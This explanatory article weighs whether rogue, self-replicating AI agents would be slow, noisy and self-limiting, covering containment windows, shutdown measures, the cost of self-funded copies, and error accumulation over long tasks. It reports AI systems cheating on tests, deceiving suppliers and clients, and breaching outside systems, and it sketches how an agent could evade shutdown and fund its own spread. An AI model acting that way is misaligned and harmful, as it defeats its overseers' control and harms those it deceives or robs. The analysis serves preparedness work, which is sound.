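# Arguments that rogue AI agents would be slow, noisy and self-limiting

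## What the claim says and how a containment window is measured

An AI agent consists of a trained model, usually a large language model, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A rogue agent is an AI system that takes consequential actions its operator did not authorise, whether or not it aims to escape control. The term covers an agent that copies itself to a rented server to keep running, and also one that breaks into another company's database because the answers to its assigned task are there.

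People disagree widely about how fast such agents would spread. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has the first self-replicating agents appear in mid-2026 and multiply to about 100,000 by November. If they started from a single copy at the beginning of July, their number would double roughly every week. Others expect rogue agents to be slow, noisy and self-limiting, so people would have days or weeks to stop one. The question became practical in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI compromised Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July.

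Much of the argument depends on what an agent needs to run. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Running it to produce output is called inference, and this uses computing power at every step the agent takes. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so others can run it without the developer's servers or permission. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users access the model through the developer or a licensed cloud company.

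### The claim and its five limits

At its strongest, the claim doesn't depend on the agent being stupid. It holds that an agent outside human control faces five limits at once, and that easing one tends to tighten another. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes but usually costs more to run. An agent that earns money to pay its bills has to deal with customers, marketplaces and payment companies, any of which can report or block it. An agent that keeps quiet gives up speed, and with it the chance to spread before somebody looks. On this view a rogue agent may well do serious damage, but it stays stoppable for days or weeks. The limits are these:

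- Inference cost: every step uses computing power that somebody has to pay for, so an agent without income or stolen hardware slows down or stops.
- Accumulating errors: an agent works from its own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spread through a long plan and ruin it.
- Conspicuous resource use: heavy computation, network traffic and spending show up in logs and on bills.
- Dependence on a few providers: a small number of companies sell most of the model access, cloud computing, hosting and payment services that an agent runs on, and each can cut off a customer.
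- Poor operational security: agents often lack the habits by which a skilled intruder avoids leaving identifying traces, so investigators have evidence to follow.

Cost and errors mainly slow the agent down, which gives responders more time. Conspicuous resource use and carelessly left traces mainly make it easier to detect, which reduces the time responders need. Dependence on providers somewhat slows and exposes the agent, and it also means the agent relies on services that responders can shut off.

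The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, gives the claim some support. It found that agents at the time lost track of their progress on longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require. But it also reported that the length of task agents could handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, so its finding about long tasks was bound to become outdated quickly.

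### The window and the response

The containment window is the time from an agent's first unauthorised action until stopping it is no longer practical. Response time starts at the same moment and ends at effective shutdown. It has three parts: noticing that something is wrong, tracing it to a particular agent on particular machines and accounts, and stopping it. Containment succeeds when

noticing + tracing + stopping < containment window.

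Success in this sense means only that the agent stops. An agent that deletes a hospital's records in its first hour and loses server access in its second counts as a success, even though it did the harm within the window.

In most accounts, redundancy closes the window. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a capable system already operates independently but still relies on identifiable computers and networks because it has not yet built a distributed presence. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, say that persistence becomes practical once agents start new copies faster than responders take copies down. Before that point, shutting down the one host or account an agent runs on still disables it, even if it earns enough money to cover its own costs.

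Suppose, for illustration, that each copy starts another every five days on average, and responders remove a copy after it has run for ten days on average. The population then grows by about 10% a day and doubles in a week. If responders cut the average life of a copy to two days, the population halves in a little over two days, even though the agent is the same. The containment window therefore depends on the responders as well as the agent. Faster responders shorten their own response time and also lengthen the window in which they must respond.

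Stopping an agent also becomes impractical gradually. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by what it would take to stop them. In the mildest class, the developer can act without outside help and disrupts at most a single datacentre. The next class requires restrictions on networks and computing clusters. In the worst class, governments would have to shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage. He expects the disruption needed to increase sharply once an agent spreads beyond one datacentre, because by then it has probably reached many machines rather than two or three. The end of the containment window therefore depends partly on how much disruption the authorities are willing to cause.

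A pause doesn't count as a shutdown either. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which takes away an agent's freedom to operate, from neutralisation, which removes the agent itself. If responders lift the restrictions before they finish removing the agent, it can start operating again. His example is an agent that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that restrictions have eased, then restarts the model. He concedes that such an agent would need access credentials for a great many devices and might run extremely slowly. Still, response time has to include the search for leftover copies.

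Records of real incidents measure response time but not the containment window. If a company shuts an agent down after eight days, the company's response time was eight days, but the window might have been six hours or six months. If the agent made no attempt to survive, the incident doesn't directly measure how long responders would have had against one that did.

### Noise that nobody acts on

Noise shortens the response only if somebody acts on it. In an invented example, a software company uses an agent to maintain its test suite. The agent runs short of computing power and uses the company's cloud key to rent servers that nobody approved.

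- Day 0: The agent rents its first server.
- Day 1: The cloud company emails a spending alert to a shared mailbox that nobody checks.
- Day 4: Network monitoring flags a large transfer. The analyst on duty recognises the company's own automation and closes the ticket.
- Day 9: The agent opens an account with a second hosting company.
- Day 15: The second host forwards a complaint about suspicious traffic, and it joins a queue.
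- Day 22: The finance department questions the monthly bill, and the security team opens an investigation.
- Day 24: Investigators trace the spending to the agent and find the second account.
- Day 25: They revoke the key and shut down the servers at both hosts.

The company took 22 days to notice the agent, two to trace it and one to stop it, for a total of 25 days. The agent never hid, and it set off three warnings in the first 15 days. The company's response would fit within a 30-day containment window with five days to spare, but a ten-day window would have closed before the investigation began, so no improvement to the shutdown procedure would have helped.

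The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, quotes a complaint from an incident debrief that there had been alerts but they "did not rise to the right level". It recommends severity rules for slow attacks in which no single event looks critical, and a record of what an organisation's own automation normally does, so that hostile automation stands out. SANS also says that decoys placed throughout a network, such as fake credentials that exist only to raise an alarm, can help defenders. They can catch a fast, indiscriminate agent, whereas a careful human intruder would leave them alone.

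Odd behaviour from an AI system is perhaps even easier to explain away. A researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology observes in its *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control that people often dismiss warning behaviours in working products as "glitches". The five-level warning scale in the institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* puts isolated incidents in deployed systems at Level 2 and evidence of strategic concealment at Level 4. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few containment options remain. Someone who waits for unmistakable evidence may therefore lose most of the containment window.

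Tracing and stopping an agent can also take a long time. SANS sets responders the goal of turning tens of thousands of digital traces into one timeline in days rather than weeks, but even days would be too slow for a window of hours. *Infinite Potential*, from the research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. Even when a team knows where an agent is, it can lose days looking for someone with the authority to shut it down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

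### Where the agent runs

The five limits do not bind equally everywhere. Most depends on whose computers run the model and who can refuse it service.

An agent inside its developer's systems runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. Inference cost barely restrains it, because the developer is already paying, and its extra use may go unnoticed within a very large legitimate load. But it depends entirely on one provider, and the developer holds the logs and can shut it down. Errors and careless traces also hinder it. The containment window stays open until the agent copies itself out or gains control of the systems that would stop it. Somani and colleagues warn about the second possibility, saying that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

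An agent can also run outside the developer's systems while still calling a closed model through a provider. *Personality self replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, examines this arrangement using OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. One such agent differs from another only in a set of text files totalling about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte. A home connection of ten megabits per second could upload the text files in less than a second, but would need more than nine days for the weights. The agent is therefore easy to copy, and it is hard to notice because to a hosting company it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Detection becomes the hard part of the response, and dependence on providers limits the agent much more than conspicuous resource use does. The model's provider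 can refuse the agent's requests, the host can shut down its server, and payment companies can freeze conventional funds, although cryptocurrency is harder to block. The agent must also pay for every request unless it has free or stolen access.

An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, or of a closed model whose weights it has stolen, has no model provider to cut it off. But it has to find powerful hardware, so inference cost and conspicuous resource use limit it more than they limit an agent that sends requests to somebody else's servers. It also still depends on hosting companies unless it runs on hijacked machines. Errors matter more for an agent using an open-weight model, to the extent that these models lag behind closed ones on long tasks. Somani and colleagues add that open models are harder to defend against because people can obtain and modify them with little oversight,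 so no developer necessarily sees the early warnings.

An agent can move between these positions. One that relies on a closed model can switch providers, or fall back on an open-weight model once a good enough one exists. Its containment window may then last no longer than the switch takes.

### Why the length of the window matters

If the window lasts days or weeks, responders can treat a rogue agent much like other computer crime. Security staff investigate, hosting companies deal with abuse complaints, and prosecutors apply for warrants and ask their counterparts abroad for help. If it lasts only hours, most of that work won't have started when the window closes, so responders have to rely on measures that were authorised and installed beforehand.

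Gruetzemacher's framework includes both circuit-breakers and escalatory measures. Circuit-breakers are automatic and in place before the incident, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that rapidly shut down a nuclear reactor. Escalatory measures are deliberate, need approval at progressively higher levels, and stay in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. He assigns circuit-breakers mainly to accidents, where breaking a connection ends the problem, and escalation to agents that actively resist control, because an adversary adapts. That division is safe only if the containment window is long, because an agent that works against its responders is the one most likely to use the hours they spend seeking approval. Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could move too fast for human decisions, and for those he allows automatic triggers with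 extreme thresholds. He has good reason to be reluctant to go further, because a false alarm could kill people if it cut off a region's network or power rather than just halting one agent.

A government that underestimates the containment window, preparing for hours when it has weeks, spends money on machinery it does not need and may put up with some false alarms. Overestimating the window is harder to correct, because a government that prepared for weeks can't make up the difference during an incident that leaves it only hours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns in its *Summary* (2026) of its proposals for governing AI that the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down unsafe AI systems could take years to build.

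## What it costs a rogue agent to keep running, and whether it could pay

A rogue agent that has to buy its own computing power needs an income. If each copy earns more than it costs to run, the agent can spend the difference on more copies. If each copy earns less, the number of copies falls as the money runs out, unless the agent can run for free on stolen model access or hijacked hardware.

### The growth calculation

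Three quantities decide how fast such a population grows:

- Income (I) is what one copy earns in a month, after marketplace fees, refunds and work that nobody pays for.
- Running cost (R) is what one copy spends in a month on inference, hosting and anything else it needs to keep working.
- Start-up cost (S) is what the agent spends to get another copy to the point of earning, including deposits, failed attempts and the new copy's unpaid first days.

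If the agent reinvests its whole surplus at the end of each month, then

monthly growth rate = (I − R) / S.

If a copy earns $1,500 a month and costs $1,000 a month to run, it has a monthly surplus of $500. If starting a new copy costs $1,000, that surplus pays for half of one, so the population grows by 50% a month. The population would double each month if the surplus equalled the start-up cost.

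Shutdowns make growth harder, because a copy has to earn back its start-up cost before somebody removes it. If a copy survives for L months on average, the population grows only when

(I − R) × L > S.

Responders can therefore make a profitable agent unprofitable without touching its income, simply by removing copies sooner.

### A worked example at late-2026 prices

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which cloud companies usually rent out in servers of eight. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips hold about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. An open-weight model of 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit and leave about 400 gigabytes for the text that the agents are working on. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for an H200 to $5.40 an hour from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, a server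 of eight costs $43.20 an hour, $1,037 a day or about $31,500 a month.

Suppose the server runs 40 agents at once, each writing about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. The true number depends on the model, how much text each agent keeps in memory and how fast it has to write. With 40 agents, each costs $1.08 an hour, or $788 a month, which it must earn to break even. If starting another copy costs $1,200, each agent must earn $1,988 a month for the population to double in a month.

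| Agents sharing the server | Cost per agent-hour | Monthly income to break even | Monthly income to double in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $43.20 | $31,536 | $32,736 |
| 10 | $4.32 | $3,154 | $4,354 |
| 40 | $1.08 | $788 | $1,988 |
| 100 | $0.43 | $315 | $1,515 |

The choice of provider affects the cost per agent less than the number of agents on each server. IntuitionLabs found in October 2026 that Amazon's cloud business charged $55.04 an hour for eight H100s, which are older and have less memory than H200s, while Lambda charged $31.92. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a buyer and a supplier in China treated 134,000 yuan a month, roughly $19,000, as a workable rent for an H200 server. With 40 agents on each server, these prices come to about $480 to $1,000 per agent a month.

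However, a lone agent can't rent a fortieth of a server. Until it has work for many copies, it pays for idle capacity, and a single copy would have to earn $43.20 an hour by itself. The agent also has to expand by a whole server at a time.

Shutdowns push the income each copy needs much higher. If copies last ten days on average, each has to earn at a rate of about $4,400 a month to keep the population steady. If responders cut the average to two days, that rises to about $19,000 a month.

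The 100,000 copies in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, running 40 to a server, would need 2,500 servers containing 20,000 GPUs and cost $79 million a month. For their number to double every week, each copy would have to earn around $6,000 a month, even if none were shut down.

For the first few days, though, an agent may not need any income. With $10,000, it could keep 40 copies running on one server for more than nine days, but all of them would be lost when the host switched that server off. It couldn't spread far on that money, because ten servers would use it up in less than a day. Cost therefore does little to stop a small agent from lasting through a response of several days, but it does more to stop the agent from spreading so widely in that time that it can no longer be contained.

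### Buying the same work by the token

An agent can also pay a company for each token a model reads and writes, instead of renting a server. It then pays nothing while idle but much more while working.

Google's Android team publishes how long coding agents take to attempt 30 programming tasks and how much they cost. In the November 2026 results in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its highest setting took 70.7 hours and cost $1,575 per full run, or about $22 per agent-hour. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese developer that has published the weights of an earlier Kimi model, cost about $12 per agent-hour. In a smaller test, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran models three times on each of 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $75 for all 63 runs, with a median of 5.4 minutes per run, which is about $13 per agent-hour if the median is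 close to the average.

A copy working around the clock would pay nearly $9,000 a month at $12 an hour and over $16,000 at $22, or 11 to 20 times the cost in the server example. The difference is partly the seller's margin and partly that the priced models are larger or run more intensively than the one in the example. The gap is also a reason to doubt the assumption of 40 agents per server, which may be too high for the best open-weight models. With only ten per server, running a copy there would cost about a third as much as paying Kimi's price.

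### Cost per hour of human work

The cost of running an agent for an hour is not the same as the cost of getting an hour's worth of skilled human work from it. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the second in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He starts from a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. He then divides the cost of attempting a task of that length by the length. If an attempt at a two-hour task costs $20, the hourly cost is $10, however quickly the agent finishes.

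Ord read the costs off a chart published by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The chart plots the time horizon each model reached against the money spent on each task. At first, the time horizon grows faster than spending, but then returns diminish until the curve is nearly flat. At their cheapest points, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But costs rose steeply near the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

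Suppose that a rogue agent built on GPT-5 charged the human price for its work and clients paid only for successes. A 45-minute job would cost it about $10 to attempt and pay $90 half the time, so the agent would make about $35 on average. A two-hour job, among the most impressive it could do, would cost $240 to attempt and pay $240 half the time, so the agent would lose $120 on average. Ord concludes that the gap between what agents can do and what they can do economically will grow.

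He calls his evidence moderate. It covers a handful of models, all now superseded, and the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were only METR's estimates. He suspects that the true costs of those models were several times lower. Even so, the pattern matters for the cost argument, because a rogue agent may be capable of a job and still not earn enough from it to cover its running costs.

### Tests of earning money

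Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, created Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It has to find suppliers online, bargain with them by email, and deal with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it. Its score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than even the top models make.

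In a competitive version in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same simulated street. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is roughly $900 a month, slightly more than it costs to run a copy day and night. But a vending machine doesn't need constant attention. A year in the single-player version takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $600 to $1,000 on the server in the example. If a real business earned as much as the simulated one, it would cover its inference costs about ten times over.

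Some of the money came from behaviour that real businesses would notice. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, broke 11 pricing truces with its rivals, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. This behaviour carried little penalty in the simulation, but a rogue agent that cheated real suppliers and customers would invite complaints.

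AI agents have done worse at running real shops, though they have improved. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop from a refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over chat, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and, for a time, told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

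The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better records, a web browser and a routine for checking costs before quoting a price. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to forcing the model to follow procedures. A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. The shop still needed a lot of human help, and the agent was given no way to make payments itself, so that a person would always check its purchases.

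In June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told a Fortune conference that he doubted humans could do much better at the vending business. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and the agent his company set up for Fortune's staff had mixed results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the agent lost track of orders when dozens arrived at once, recorded purchases it had never made, and then ordered everything the night before the event, though the goods arrived just in time.

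A full-sized shop is harder to run. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff but also placed large unnecessary orders. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought the shop was unlikely to make a profit within three months. In April 2026, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* described a shop with no price tags, an odd assortment of goods and many candles.

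Sales figures from these projects are also weak evidence of the surplus a rogue agent could earn. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in sales from seven real machines, before subtracting the cost of the stock. Luna's employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. A rogue agent would have no company to sign its leases, employ its staff and pay for its mistakes.

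### Freelance work

Online freelancing suits a rogue agent better, because it needs no stock or premises. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how often agents can do such work well enough for a paying client to accept it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, in fields such as 3D design, video, architecture and data analysis. The projects were worth $632.60 on average, with a median of $200. Human judges compare each agent's result with the one a professional delivered.

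When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for July 2026. The testers also raised the agents' spending limit. Dividing that limit by the success rate gives the most an accepted project could have cost on average.

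| Agent | Success rate | Spending limit per project | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |

An average project pays about $633. If the agents had spent their full budgets, Opus 4.8 would have made a tiny profit and the others a loss. Actual spending was lower because the testers set budgets that agents would seldom exhaust, so all of these agents may have done better financially than the table suggests. Fable 5 was nearly twice as successful as Opus 4.8 but had three times the budget, much as Ord's argument would predict for work near the limit of a model's ability.

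The result is different for an agent on its own server. The test allows up to 24 hours per project, and 24 hours on the server in the example costs $26. An agent that did one average project a day would break even at a success rate of 4.1% and could double its numbers in a month at 10.3%. The leaderboard lists no open-weight models, so it is unknown whether a model that a rogue agent could run itself would reach either rate. Kryukov and Petrov found that the open-weight Kimi K3 was only two percentage points behind the leaders on the short Ruby on Rails tasks, but those tasks are much narrower.

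A good success rate on the index doesn't show that an agent could earn an income, because the projects exclude work that requires direct contact with the client, and the agent doesn't have to win the job or get paid for it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and that high scores wouldn't mean that agents could replace a profession from end to end. An agent with a 16% success rate would leave 84% of its clients with unacceptable work, and a freelancer with that record would soon run out of clients or lose the account.

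A rogue agent could try to submit only its good work, but it may be unable to identify it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept them. The judge overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 passed off a generated picture as a rendering of its 3D model, a deception that only someone who opens the model would notice.

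### Theft

An agent that steals money doesn't need satisfied clients. Anthropic's 2025 study of smart contracts tested how much AI agents could steal in simulation. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically, so a flaw in its code can let someone withdraw other people's money. The researchers collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced exploits worth $4.6 million on contracts attacked after the models' training data ended.

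That figure comes from contracts already known to be vulnerable. In a second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Each found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 in model fees, so the profit was $218, or $109 per vulnerability.

The second result is closer to a rogue agent's actual position, because the agent would have to search for targets and pay for the failed searches too. At 2025 prices, this was barely profitable. It would pay well if the same search cost a fifth as much, but owners of smart contracts could then also afford to search their own code, and an agent earns nothing from a flaw that someone has already fixed or exploited. The growth calculation also assumes a steady income, whereas income from theft is irregular, and a single large theft could pay for months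 of computing.

### Earning money and spending it

People have long argued about what responders could do about a self-replicating rogue agent that has money. One side holds that it would be hard to stop the agent from committing crimes but fairly easy to stop it from buying computing with the proceeds. It also argues that growth defeats itself, because a larger population of agents leaves more traces and becomes easier to shut down.

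The other side points to the many GPUs already around the world, including gaming hardware, and to sellers who ask for little or no identification. A population of agents divided into small, separately run groups could survive the discovery of several groups, as some hacker networks and insurgencies have. The agents would need to be competent at security and at least decent at software engineering, but not superhuman at either.

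The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Those who think rogue agents would be hard to eliminate accept that governments and companies could shut the agents out of most of the world's computing, and that the agents could hardly compete with legitimate companies that own far more of it. They mainly claim that the last few agents would be difficult to find. Those who expect rogue agents to be self-limiting have the stronger case about scale, but not about complete elimination.

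One server costs about $31,500 a month and looks like any small company's rental. The 2,500 servers needed for 100,000 copies would be harder to rent without standing out, particularly when supply is tight. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster in this market with trying to buy drugs. Refusing service raises the start-up cost in the growth formula, since an agent whose applications fail three times out of four pays for four attempts per new server. But sellers have to be checking customers before the incident begins. If they tighten the rules only after somebody has traced the agent, it may already have rented what it needs.

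### A year ahead

GPU rents rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the data company Ornn, reports that rents were up 160% since January for H200s and 35% for H100s. An October report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the increases at 143% and 54%, also citing Ornn. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that the median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the oldest group became cheaper. Akash Network cites press reports that some Nvidia systems will cost 15% to 17% more in early 2027, though it sells cloud computing and so has a reason to encourage early buying.

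Yet the price of work of a given quality has fallen quickly, because newer models need less computing to do it. In the Ruby on Rails test, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs for $75. Opus 5 had solved the same number for $120, and Fable 5 had solved 57 for $146.

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall in general vary widely. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of token prices found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year for fixed performance near the frontier. In an Oxford price index, the result per task changes with the time window chosen, which is a reason not to project any one of these rates forward.

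A rogue agent on a rented server wouldn't get the full benefit of falling token prices, because part of the fall comes from competition between sellers and from cheaper hardware. The MIT group estimates that more efficient models and software cut prices by a factor of about three each year. If rents rise by 15% and three times as many agents fit on each server, the running cost in the example falls from $788 to about $302 a month. Dividing the $788 by the group's full price decline of 5 to 10 times gives $158 to $79.

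| Case | Monthly income to break even | Monthly income to double in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | $788 | $1,988 |
| A year later, rent up 15% and efficiency up 3 times | $302 | $1,502 |
| A year later, cost down 5 times | $158 | $1,358 |
| A year later, cost down 10 times | $79 | $1,279 |

The income needed to break even falls by 62% to 90%, but the income needed to double in a month falls by only 24% to 36%, because the $1,200 start-up cost hasn't changed. If each copy earns $1,988 a month, the population's doubling time would shorten only from a month to a little over three weeks. The change is far greater near the break-even point. At late-2026 costs, a population whose copies each earn $800 a month grows by about 1% a month. A year later, the same income would let it double every six to nine weeks.

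The income may fall, though, because everybody else can buy the cheaper models too, and clients who can get a job done for a few dollars won't pay a rogue agent $600 for it. Honest work would become less profitable as agents got better at it, so a rogue agent would have to rely more on theft, fraud or jobs that clients would still pay someone they believed was human to do.

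## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent that can pay for its computing may still fail because it makes mistakes. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent and the agent never recovers from a mistake, then

probability of success = p^n.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, but only about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000. Escaping, earning money and avoiding investigators might take thousands of steps, so on this argument most rogue agents would fail through their own errors before anybody had to stop them.

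By the same formula, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task a model has an even chance of finishing from 69 steps to 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a seemingly trivial gain on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring a task's length in human working time. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing during every minute of work that a human would need. Then

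probability of success = 2^(−t/T),

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with even odds of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

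Ord found that this curve fitted the early data about as well as a more complicated one. He took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People held up better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would leave them at 0.4% on twelve-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

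### What METR's horizons measure

The values of T come from METR, which pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and reads the 50% and 80% horizons off that curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

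In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden answers. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. The estimated 50% time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers treated the cheating, and METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable.

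Ordinary measurements near the top of the range are imprecise too. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). How long the tasks take people is also uncertain, because in the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

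On 20 November, METR published newer evidence from its evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

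This weakness could matter to a rogue agent, which has to decide whom to trust and when to keep quiet. METR's older tasks also leave out much of the difficulty it would face. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work. None of the tasks involves other agents, few require economising on a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake. A rogue agent would have opponents and limited money, and one mistake could expose it.

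Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Naam's figures also describe research, where success can be hard to define. Some of a rogue agent's work is easier to check, such as whether a stolen password works.

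### A task of 168 human hours

A task that takes a person 168 working hours, the number of hours in a calendar week, would fill more than four ordinary working weeks. An agent several times faster than a person might finish it in a day or two, though it might not finish at all.

If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, this task is 10.5 half-lives long. The half-life model gives a success rate of 2^(−10.5), or about 0.07%. METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length instead. Drawn through Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% points, it is

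probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/16)^0.845),

with t in hours. For 168 hours this gives about 12%, roughly 175 times the first answer. Both curves pass through the same point at 16 hours and then extrapolate to a task ten times longer, far beyond the data.

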